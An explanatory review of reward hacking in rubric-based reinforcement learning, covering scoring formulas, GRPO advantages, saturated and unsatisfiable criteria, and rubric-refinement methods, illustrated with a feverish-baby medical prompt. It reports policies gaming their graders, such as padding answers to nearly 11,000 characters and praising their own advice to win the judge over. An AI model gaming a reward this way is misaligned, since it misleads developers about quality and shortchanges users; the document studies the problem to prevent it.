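# Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning: over-discriminative, saturated and unsatisfiable criteria, and how grounding is meant to prevent it

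## How does a rubric become a reward?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no checkable answer, such as medical advice or essay writing. A second language model grades each response against a written list of criteria, the rubric, and training makes the first model more likely to produce the kinds of response that get high grades. The method's characteristic failure is reward hacking, in which the model learns to get higher grades without giving better answers. This can result from flaws in the grading model or in the criteria, which can measure the wrong thing, stop distinguishing between responses, or require something no honest answer could provide. Grounding loosely refers to attempts to prevent this by tying criteria to something more reliable than the responses themselves, such as the task, a source document, an expert's answer or human judgement.

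### Rewards with and without an answer key

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt, and some procedure assigns each response a number, called the reward. A parameter update then makes high-reward responses more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. Training usually relies on the rewards alone, without giving the policy a description of good work, so it reinforces whatever raises them.

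In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute. A script compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on medical rubric training, uses as a case study a prompt from a parent that reads "My baby has a fever." The prompt comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. No script can mark the reply, since two excellent replies might have hardly a sentence in common. One of the physicians' criteria requires the reply to convey enough urgency without alarm and to include a referral to emergency care that is easy to find. The other requires it either to ask for the missing facts that decide whether this is an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation.

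Before rubrics, developers could handle such tasks by training a reward model on human preferences between pairs of responses, or by having a language model give each response a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to base their scores on length, formatting and the annotators' habits. They instead took rubrics, which benchmarks already used for grading, and made them the training signal.

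In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational measurement and define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The rubrics that matter most for training are those they call atomic, in which each criterion is a single proposition and the grader decides only whether it is true of the output.

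Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 such criteria for each of roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using a reference answer. Each criterion had a label, which they converted to a weight: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall". A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 responses per prompt, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each response met each criterion. The best variant beat training on single marks by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the benchmark. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but depends much less on a judge model's judgments. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing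 a rubric for each one.

### From verdicts to a score

The standard reward is the share of the rubric's weight that a response earns. Write $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ for the judge's verdict, 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. In the form that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives, the reward is

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

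The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that hold, divided by the total positive weight. A response that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty therefore scores 1.

An invented rubric for the fever prompt shows the arithmetic. Its first two criteria are loosely based on the physicians' criteria, and A to D are four hypothetical responses.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
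|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says plainly when the baby needs urgent care | 5 | met | met | met | – |
| Seeks the missing facts, or gives advice for each likely case | 3 | met | met | – | – |
| Reminds the parent to offer fluids | 1 | met | – | met | met |
| Uses no unexplained medical terms | 1 | met | – | met | met |
| **Reward** | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Some rubrics also contain negative criteria, which describe faults. Suppose the rubric has a fifth line, "recommends a test the baby does not need", with weight −4. If response A recommends such a test, its total falls from 10 points to 6 and it scores 6/10 = 0.6. If D does, its total falls from 2 to −2, and clipping raises its score from −0.2 to 0.

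Other papers score pitfalls differently. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them as virtues ("avoids misinformation") and divide by the sum of all weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative phrasing but gives credit for each fault avoided, and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. Under either scheme, an empty reply earns 4/14, or about 0.29, on the five-line fever rubric because it doesn't recommend the test. Under the clipped formula it earns 0. These differences mostly disappear in training. Apart from the clip, each formula is a linear function of the same quantity, points earned minus penalties incurred, and the standardisation described below removes differences of offset and scale. The clip still matters because it gives every response below zero the same score.

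It is unclear how much the weights matter. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on a 1,000-prompt part of HealthBench, against 37.2% with the full rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. They suspect that language models struggle to write useful pitfall criteria because they must guess the policy's most likely mistakes in advance.

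An alternative to the weighted sum is to have the judge read the whole rubric and return one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. The weighted sum is still more common, and it lets anyone see how much each criterion contributed to the reward.

### From a score to an advantage

A reward of 0.7 might be the best the policy can do on a hard prompt or a poor result on an easy one. Reinforcement learning therefore compares each reward with a baseline, and the difference is called the advantage.

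An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and most of the rubric work described here relies on it. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, the rollout group, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For response $j$ with reward $R_j$, the group-relative advantage is

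$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group.

The four fever responses, A to D, have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.675. Their deviations from the mean are 0.325, 0.125, 0.025 and −0.475, and the standard deviation is 0.295. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out this version of the standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses. Dividing by one fewer would give 0.340. Dividing each deviation by 0.295 gives advantages of about 1.10 for A, 0.42 for B, 0.08 for C and −1.61 for D.

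Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. The update makes the tokens in A more probable and those in D less probable, and it barely changes the probabilities of those in C, whose reward is close to the average. GRPO limits how far a single update can shift a token's probability, and many implementations add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Because the reward is a sum, the advantage is also a sum, with one term per criterion. Each term is the criterion's share of the weight, times the response's verdict minus the group's average verdict, divided by the standard deviation. For response D, the missing advice on urgent care contributes −1.27 and the missing questions −0.51, while the fluids and the plain language together add 0.17. A criterion with the same verdict for all four responses would contribute nothing to any of their advantages.

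A response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group. Replacing D with a second copy of A raises the mean to 0.875 and lowers C's advantage from 0.08 to −1.35, even though C itself is unchanged.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when the scores in a group hardly vary, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Suppose the policy has improved and all four fever responses meet every criterion except the fluids reminder, which only one of them includes. The rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The response with the reminder gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the perfect answer earned in the first group, and the other three get −0.58. The reminder is worth only a tenth of the reward, but it now determines the whole update for that prompt, so its low weight no longer limits its influence as a developer might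 have intended.

If all four responses score the same, every numerator is zero and the reward provides no training signal. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it, such as 0.0001 in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore lists as its first requirement that the reward vary whenever the responses differ in quality.

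### Two routes to reward hacking

Reward hacking is older than rubrics, and its definitions vary. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing rubrics before training, follows Skalse and colleagues (2022) in defining it as raising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective. Because the true objective sometimes stays the same, a slightly wider definition suits rubrics better, in which reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the developers wanted it to measure. This doesn't require the policy to have any intent, only an update that favours high rewards.

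Mahmoud and colleagues separate two ways in which this happens. In one, which they call verifier failure, the judge credits a response with something it does not contain. They sorted the mistaken credits in their own training runs and found three recurring patterns, which the fever prompt can illustrate. First, a criterion may require the reply to ask for the baby's age and temperature, and the judge passes a reply that asks only for the age. Second, the reply may list warning signs without telling the parent to seek help, and the judge credits it with that advice anyway. Third, the judge may accept a general remark about doctors as an urgent referral. To detect these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same responses and rubric to a panel of three stronger models from different companies. Because the responses and rubric are the same, any difference in scores comes from the judge.

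They call the other route rubric-design limitations, where the judge is right about every criterion but the rubric rewards the wrong things or leaves out something that matters. A better judge cannot fix this because it would still apply the same faulty rubric. To test for the problem, strong judges compare responses with the rubric and again without it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges can favour the trained model when they use the rubric, but favour the model as it was before training when they don't.

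*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes part of that diagnosis, blaming much of the problem on the weighted sum rather than on gaps in the rubric. In a sum, points from one criterion can replace points from another, so a policy that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with easy extras. In the fever example the extras are worth only 2 points against 8, so the policy has little to gain from them. The medical rubrics in the paper's experiments have around 30 criteria, and the points from extras add up. A policy trained on such rubrics answered the five words about the baby with nearly 11,000 characters and, in the evaluating judge's view, met neither of the physicians' two criteria. This still belongs to the second route, because the reward would have favoured the long answer even if the training judge had read every sentence correctly.

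The distinction matters when comparing studies, because some definitions cover only one route. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy learning to cater to the training judge's preferences, and measures it as the gap between that judge and a stronger one. A method could close that gap completely without making a badly designed rubric any less harmful.

### Criteria that go wrong

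Three kinds of criterion matter in the second route. A saturated criterion is one that every response in the current group satisfies. For example, "uses no unexplained medical terms" would soon be saturated for a policy that has learned to write plainly. An over-discriminative criterion separates responses well, but on something the task does not require. "Lists at least eight possible causes of fever" would split almost any group, but a worried parent has no use for the list. An unsatisfiable criterion is one that no correct and honest answer can meet, such as "states what is causing this baby's fever", because nobody can know the cause from a five-word prompt.

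An unsatisfiable criterion is easy to confuse with one that is merely unreached, meaning that some answer could satisfy it but none of the sampled ones does. If no response in a group asks for the baby's age, the judge gives every response a zero on that criterion. It should also give every response a zero on the criterion that demands the cause, because no honest answer can meet it. Since the verdicts are the same in both cases, they can't be used on their own to determine whether the policy could still learn to meet a criterion honestly.

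None of these labels is standard. *RuACT* (2026) uses the terms "inactive" and "unreachable" rubrics. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) counts a criterion as "active" only if it passes several tests, including a standard deviation in its scores above 5% of their possible range. Chen and colleagues have a category of "comparative-discriminative" rubrics, which are designed to bring out differences between candidate responses, and the name is not meant as a criticism.

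"Grounded" is even harder to define. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics into task-grounded, knowledge-grounded and behaviour-grounded, and they class comparative rubrics as behaviour-grounded because the criteria derive from what models actually wrote. This classification is too broad for preventing reward hacking, because a criterion drawn only from the differences between two responses has no support outside those responses. Grounding in the stricter sense requires such support from the task, a source, a reference answer or a person.

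### Static and evolving rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues wrote their rubrics once and did not change them during training. Such static rubrics require few resources, and anyone can inspect them in advance, but they can become outdated as the policy changes. A criterion that distinguished between responses in the first week may give every response the same score by the third, and the policy may develop faults that no criterion covers because no early response showed them.

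Evolving rubrics change during training. An early example, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), derives criteria from comparisons between pairs of responses. It treats the true reward as a function of hidden criteria and argues that a good rubric must identify all of them. The rubric generator, the model that writes the criteria, stays fixed in some systems and is trained in others. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) see the appeal of rubrics that change with the policy, but warn that updating the two together risks feedback loops and criteria that drift. A static rubric can be wrong from the start, but an evolving one can also change to reward the policy's new errors, particularly if its new criteria come from the policy's own responses.

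## Why choose criteria that separate responses?

A criterion adds nothing to the advantages if every response gets the same verdict on it, so designers look for criteria that some responses meet and others don't. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives a small example. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid. The researchers consider the first addition useful and the second unnecessary, but both answers get full marks and therefore the same advantage.

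A criterion affects the update more when it splits the group of responses more evenly. If a share $p$ of the responses meet a criterion that carries a fraction $v$ of the rubric's weight, the standard deviation of its contribution to the rewards is $v\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a group of 16, that is $0.5v$ when eight responses meet the criterion, about $0.24v$ when only one does, and zero when all 16 do.

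Criteria that separate responses become more necessary during training. As the policy improves, its responses score close together near the top of the scale, where a coarse rubric can no longer rank them. There is also a theoretical argument that ranking errors do the most harm at the top of the scale.

### Errors at the top of the scale

That argument comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, who study over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. They compare the true reward $r^\star$, which nobody can observe, with the proxy reward $r$ that developers use in training. The policy maximises its expected proxy reward minus a penalty, which is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. For this objective the best possible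 policy has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ a response and $r$ its proxy reward. Training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With $\beta=0.1$, a response with a proxy reward of 1 gains a factor of about 2.7 over one with a reward of 0.9, and about 22,000 over one with a reward of 0. The policy soon produces almost only responses with proxy rewards near the maximum.

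To describe the proxy's errors, Zhang and colleagues use a function $f$ that converts true reward into proxy reward. Their theorem assumes that the true rewards of the original model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a reward can be read as a percentile, and that the proxy rewards have the same even spread. The proxy can therefore put responses in the wrong order but cannot bunch them together. Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so a good proxy and a bad one move the policy equally far. They differ in the win rate, the chance that a response from the trained policy is truly better than a fresh one from the original model:

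$$\text{win rate}=\int_0^1 q(u)\,h(u)\,du,\qquad h(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}.$$

Here $q(u)$ is the true quality of responses that the proxy scores at $u$. The win rate is the average of $q(u)$ weighted by $h(u)$, which grows exponentially with the proxy score. At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of the proxy's scale has 63% of the weight and the bottom half has less than 1%.

The table applies the formula to a correct proxy and two faulty ones. One faulty proxy ranks the worst half of the responses in reverse order, and the other reverses the best half.

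| Penalty constant $\beta$ | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Mistakes about bad responses hardly matter once the penalty is weak, but mistakes about good ones produce the typical over-optimization curve. The win rate rises at first, then falls back towards 0.5, where the trained policy is no better than the original. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a proxy can misjudge most responses and still come close to the best achievable win rate if it ranks the top 10% correctly. Even in the worst case, ranking the top 40% correctly was nearly enough.

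Real rubrics break some of these assumptions. Because $f$ converts true reward directly into proxy reward, two equally good responses must get the same score. But real criteria commonly mislead training by favouring the longer of two equally good answers. The assumption of evenly spread scores also rules out large ties, which a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria routinely produces. The formula describes the optimum of the objective, which a GRPO run of limited length may never reach. The basic conclusion probably still holds, since it follows from the exponential weighting.

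In theory, however, separating tied responses helps only if the new order is right more often than it is wrong. Suppose a proxy gives the whole top half of the responses the same score. As the penalty weakens, the policy ends up sampling evenly from that half, so the win rate approaches 0.75. It would approach 1 if the proxy ranked the top half correctly, and 0.5 if it ranked that half in reverse order.

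### Refining a rubric with strong answers

An untrained policy rarely writes excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. When they trained a conventional reward model on pairs of medical answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting policy won only 22.4% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, compared with 26.8% when the reward model was trained on the policy's own answers. Training on both kinds of answers raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged at about 0.30. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features of the stronger model's answers. They argue that a rubric avoids much of this problem because it rewards only stated qualities.

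In their procedure, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. A judge scores a pool of strong answers with this rubric and selects the top two. GPT-4.1 then compares the two answers and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria to capture the differences between them. The cycle repeats with whichever answers now score highest. GPT-4.1's instructions include the rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of a rubric's items.

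One example is a question about the likely diagnosis for a girl with recurrent pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro identify an infected clot in a vein behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then adds several criteria, two of which separate the answers. One requires urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the other requires a mention of other nerves that the clot may affect. The scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

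The imaging criterion is easy to defend on medical grounds, although the question asked only for the diagnosis. But the order could easily have been different, because only the losing answer explains how an infection spreads from the face to the vein, and a criterion about that would have favoured it. GPT-4.1 had no label showing which answer was better.

To test the procedure, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. They varied the answers that GPT-4.1 compared when it revised the rubrics. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. The win rates are measured against Qwen3-8B, the developer's post-trained version of the same base model. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two stronger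 responses was better.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate | Agreement on stronger pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% |

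Better answers and more rounds of comparison both helped. Diversity added 3 points to the health win rate but only 0.7 points in finance. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with several diverse pairs kept their gains much longer, but they also eventually over-optimized.

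Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error when measuring agreement, which is why a rubric could score below the 50% expected from guessing. Breaking ties at random would also have raised the score, so the rise from 40.3% to 49.2% doesn't show that the new criteria usually put the better response first. The HealthBench gains are stronger evidence because physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria.

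The win rates have a different limitation, since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. The researchers deliberately treated GPT-4.1's preferences as the truth so they could isolate the effect of the answers it compared. But this also removes most of the risk that the model writing the criteria is wrong about which answer is better.

### Adding harder criteria

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison to build a much larger dataset of rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. Because they worry that ordinary rubrics give strong models nothing more to learn from, they make theirs harder in three stages.

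In the first stage, a model drafts a rubric from the prompt, a reference response and a list of principles for writing good criteria. The reference response is meant to prevent what Li and colleagues call rubric drift, in which criteria become generic or lose their connection to the task. Next, they merge drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and combine two criteria only when they mean exactly the same thing. In the last stage, difficulty evolution, they give a model two high-scoring responses and ask it for stricter criteria that distinguish an exceptional answer from an excellent one. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles a particular edge case within a certain running time.

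The medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scores only about 0.6 on the dataset, so smaller models have plenty of room to improve.

Li and colleagues measured each stage by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the resulting medical rubrics. LLMEval-Med is a second clinical benchmark, which physicians validated.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
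|---|---|---|
| Written directly by one model | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Adding harder criteria accounts for 1.2 of the 5.3 points gained on HealthBench and 3.9 of the 7.8 on LLMEval-Med. On HealthBench, the principles and the reference response together contributed more than twice as much. It is unclear how much of the gain from the harder criteria comes from their difficulty, because this final stage keeps all the old criteria and so also makes the rubric longer. The experiment did not test adding the same number of ordinary criteria.

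In another comparison, Li and colleagues kept the medical questions used by Gunjal and colleagues but wrote new rubrics for them. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. This is a large gain from changing only the rubrics, although the new rubrics were also produced with stronger models.

The best model was trained first on high-scoring example answers and then on the rubrics. It scored 69.3 on HealthBench, against 67.2 for GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark, the same training method produced a score of 58.5, against 85.7 for GPT-5. The HealthBench result therefore shows how far rubric training can raise scores on a rubric-graded benchmark, but it is much weaker evidence of general ability.

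### Comparing the policy with an earlier version

The comparisons in *Chasing the Tail* and *RubricHub* take place before training, so they can't reveal faults the policy develops later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* mentions an earlier project in which the policy began to praise its own advice as the most relevant, and this praise often convinced the judge.

The method, OnlineRubrics, looks for new criteria at every training step. For each prompt, it samples eight responses from the current policy and eight from a control model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs and writes criteria for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. The researchers also ask it to watch for signs of reward hacking. A further pass merges duplicates and leaves about eight new criteria.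 The judge then grades the policy's responses on these criteria and the original, human-written rubric. The next step starts again from the human-written rubric.

The mathematical case for this assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. Let $g_U$ be the update direction under the true reward, $g_R$ the direction under the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. The researchers show that

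$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1 .$$

The first factor on the right measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters $\theta$, and the second is the total size of the missing weights. Each missing criterion the method finds lowers this upper limit on the error. But the result assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. A new criterion that rewards something irrelevant would add an error that the formula leaves out.

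Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model trained in these experiments, was evaluated on several benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, where a language model chooses between two answers, its win rate was 30.0% before training. Training with human-written rubrics alone raised it to 46.4%, while OnlineRubrics raised it to 54.0% with the original model as the control and 55.0% with the previous policy. When AlpacaEval's scores are corrected for answer length, the starting point is 28.2% and the three results are 28.0%, 31.5% and 30.4%, so most of the apparent progress disappears. The advantage of OnlineRubrics over human-written rubrics also shrinks, from about 8 points to about 3.

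On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 36.2% with human-written rubrics to 37.6% and 38.1%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so even the larger gain is about four questions.

The best evidence that comparing responses helps comes from a variant that gave o3-mini one response at a time. This variant scored 48.1% on AlpacaEval without the length correction and 33.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where human-written rubrics alone did better. But on the researchers' own rubric-graded test sets, it scored almost as well as the full method.

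### Separation with and without direction

A criterion can separate two responses and still score the worse one higher. Suppose outside evidence, such as an expert's judgement, establishes that response $a$ is better than response $b$. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the judge's verdicts on some criterion, 1 for met and 0 for not met. The absolute difference $|s_a-s_b|$ measures separation without direction and equals 1 whenever the verdicts differ. The signed difference $s_a-s_b$ also captures direction, since it equals 1 if only the better response passes and −1 if only the worse one does.

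A measure that depends only on the spread of scores doesn't show whether a criterion rewards better or worse responses. If a share $p$ of responses passes a criterion, then $1-p$ passes its opposite, and the spread is $p(1-p)$ in both cases. For the parent whose baby has a fever, "lists at least eight possible causes" and "lists fewer than eight possible causes" would separate a group of replies equally well. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of what the parent needs.

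A criterion that separates two responses can easily favour the wrong one. In the limewater example, the researchers preferred the answer claiming that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion rewarding that claim would break the tie in favour of the answer with the factual error.

Knowing which response a criterion should favour requires a ranking from another source, and *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, builds its rubrics around one. It gives a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, labelled as such, and asks for criteria that explain the preference. In one example, the task is to put the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The resulting rubric has a "hard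 rule", taken from the prompt, that the response must rewrite the sentence in its negative form, and "principles", drawn from the comparison, such as preserving the rest of the original meaning. The principles must be general, so the model may not mention specific facts or names from the answers.

A judge then compares the two answers using the new rubric, and Liu and colleagues keep the rubric for that pair only if the judge picks the answer already labelled as preferred.

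The other three methods have no comparable label. Their criterion writers still judge quality, and Li and colleagues explicitly ask for criteria that the better response passes and the worse one fails, but they let the model decide which response is better.

| Method | Responses compared | Source of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Two top-scoring answers from stronger models | None beyond the writer's own judgement |
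| Li and colleagues | Two high-scoring reference responses | None beyond the writer's own judgement |
| *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* | Current policy and an earlier version | None beyond the writer's own judgement |
| Liu and colleagues | A preferred and a rejected answer | Preference labels, checked by a filter |

In the OnlineRubrics comparison, the newer policy may have learned something useful or found a way to exploit the rubric, so knowing which response came from it would not show which response is better.

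Liu and colleagues used their filtered data to train two 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses that rubric to choose between two answers. Together they averaged 70.1 across a set of benchmarks for reward models, compared with 61.7 for the best competitor of similar size and 57.7 for the same base model without this training.

The trained judge also helped improve a policy. With its preferences, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 21.6 to 23.8 on HealthBench, compared with 22.5 and 22.7 with preferences from two other reward models. The experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of answer pairs. It therefore did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit weaknesses in the rubrics over many rounds of sampling, as it could under GRPO. Liu and colleagues list that setting as future work.

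The filter is also fairly lenient. With a single pair of answers, a rubric would pass half the time if the judge guessed, and a judge that could recognise the better answer without the rubric might approve a useless one. Because the filter tests the rubric as a whole, a criterion that favours the worse answer can remain if the others outweigh it.

The labels vary in quality. For some instruction-following prompts, programs checked whether each answer satisfied the stated constraints, which is strong evidence of which answer is better. For the medical and science prompts, existing reward models ranked the answers, so the rubrics may inherit those models' bias toward length and formatting, which Gunjal and colleagues hoped to avoid by using rubrics.

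## What happens when every response satisfies a criterion?

A criterion that separates responses at the start of training often becomes saturated as the policy learns to satisfy it in every response. It then has no effect on the advantages. A criterion that every response fails has no effect either, but *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps such criteria in the rubric because they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

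A group is saturated when every response gets full marks on the entire rubric, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Responses can also tie below full marks. On the fever rubric, a reply that omits fluids and a reply that uses an unexplained medical term both score 0.9, although their faults differ.

Saturation in a sample of responses doesn't show that the policy always meets the criterion. If the policy meets a criterion with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent responses will all meet it with probability $p^G$.

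| Chance that one response meets the criterion | All 4 meet it | All 8 meet it | All 16 meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

A policy that leaves out a piece of advice one time in ten will still include it in all eight responses in 43% of groups of eight, and so will seem to have mastered it. Tian and colleagues measured this kind of error by drawing random subsets from groups of eight scored responses. The false saturation rate was 13.2% for subsets of four and 4.73% for subsets of six. Groups of eight must also miss some failures, but this test could not detect them.

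### How minor criteria take over

Saturation can redirect learning toward minor criteria as well as stop it. The fever rubric has weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Suppose all four replies now meet the two heaviest criteria, on urgent care and the missing facts. One reply also meets both minor criteria, two meet one each, and the last meets neither. The scores are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.071, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

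The two minor criteria make up only a fifth of the rubric's weight, but dividing by the standard deviation lets them determine the whole update, just as it did with the fluids reminder in the earlier example.

The effect is strongest when a single response differs from the rest. In a group of $G$ responses, its advantage is then $\pm\sqrt{G-1}$, whatever the weight of the criterion that sets it apart. The magnitude is 1.73 in a group of four, 2.65 in a group of eight and 3.87 in a group of sixteen. If eight responses are equally good and the judge wrongly denies one a single point, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. Judge errors and incidental habits can therefore have a large influence late in training, when most real differences have disappeared.

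Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which avoids this magnification. In the saturated fever group the advantages would be 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, against 0.325, 0.125, 0.025 and −0.475 in the original group, so a prompt loses influence as its responses' scores converge. This protection is incomplete because Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If most prompts saturate at about the same time, the gradients shrink together and Adam largely restores the size of the update.

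### How often groups stop varying

Identical rewards are common in practice. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the schedule of EvoLM, an earlier method in which one model alternates between 50 steps of answering prompts and 50 steps of learning to write rubrics. They tested it on 100 fixed prompts and found that every response in a group received the same reward in 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800, and in 44% by step 1,000. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

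Chen and colleagues also measured ties in their own method, RACE, which adjusts the schedule based on the rewards. In 24.5% of 32,653 groups, every response received the same reward. Every response scored 0.8 or above in 95.5% of these tied groups, and 0.2 or below in 2.2%. They conclude that ties almost always come from responses that satisfy the whole rubric.

The data support a weaker conclusion, that rubrics which reject everything cause very few of the ties. They can't distinguish a policy that has met every criterion from a weak judge that gives high marks to almost anything. The judge, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, reads the rubric and gives each response one overall mark rather than a verdict on each criterion, and a response marked 0.8 may still fail a criterion. High marks were also normal throughout the run. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups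 and, by calculation, in about 69% of the groups whose rewards varied.

RARE has more direct evidence because its judge scores each criterion separately. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write video scripts, which were scored in groups of eight against rubrics of three to eight criteria. They recorded when each original criterion first gave all eight scripts full credit. The share of criteria that had done this at least once rose throughout training, and rose faster towards the end. In runs with their best method, they replaced at least one saturated criterion in 3,336 of about 10,700 groups.

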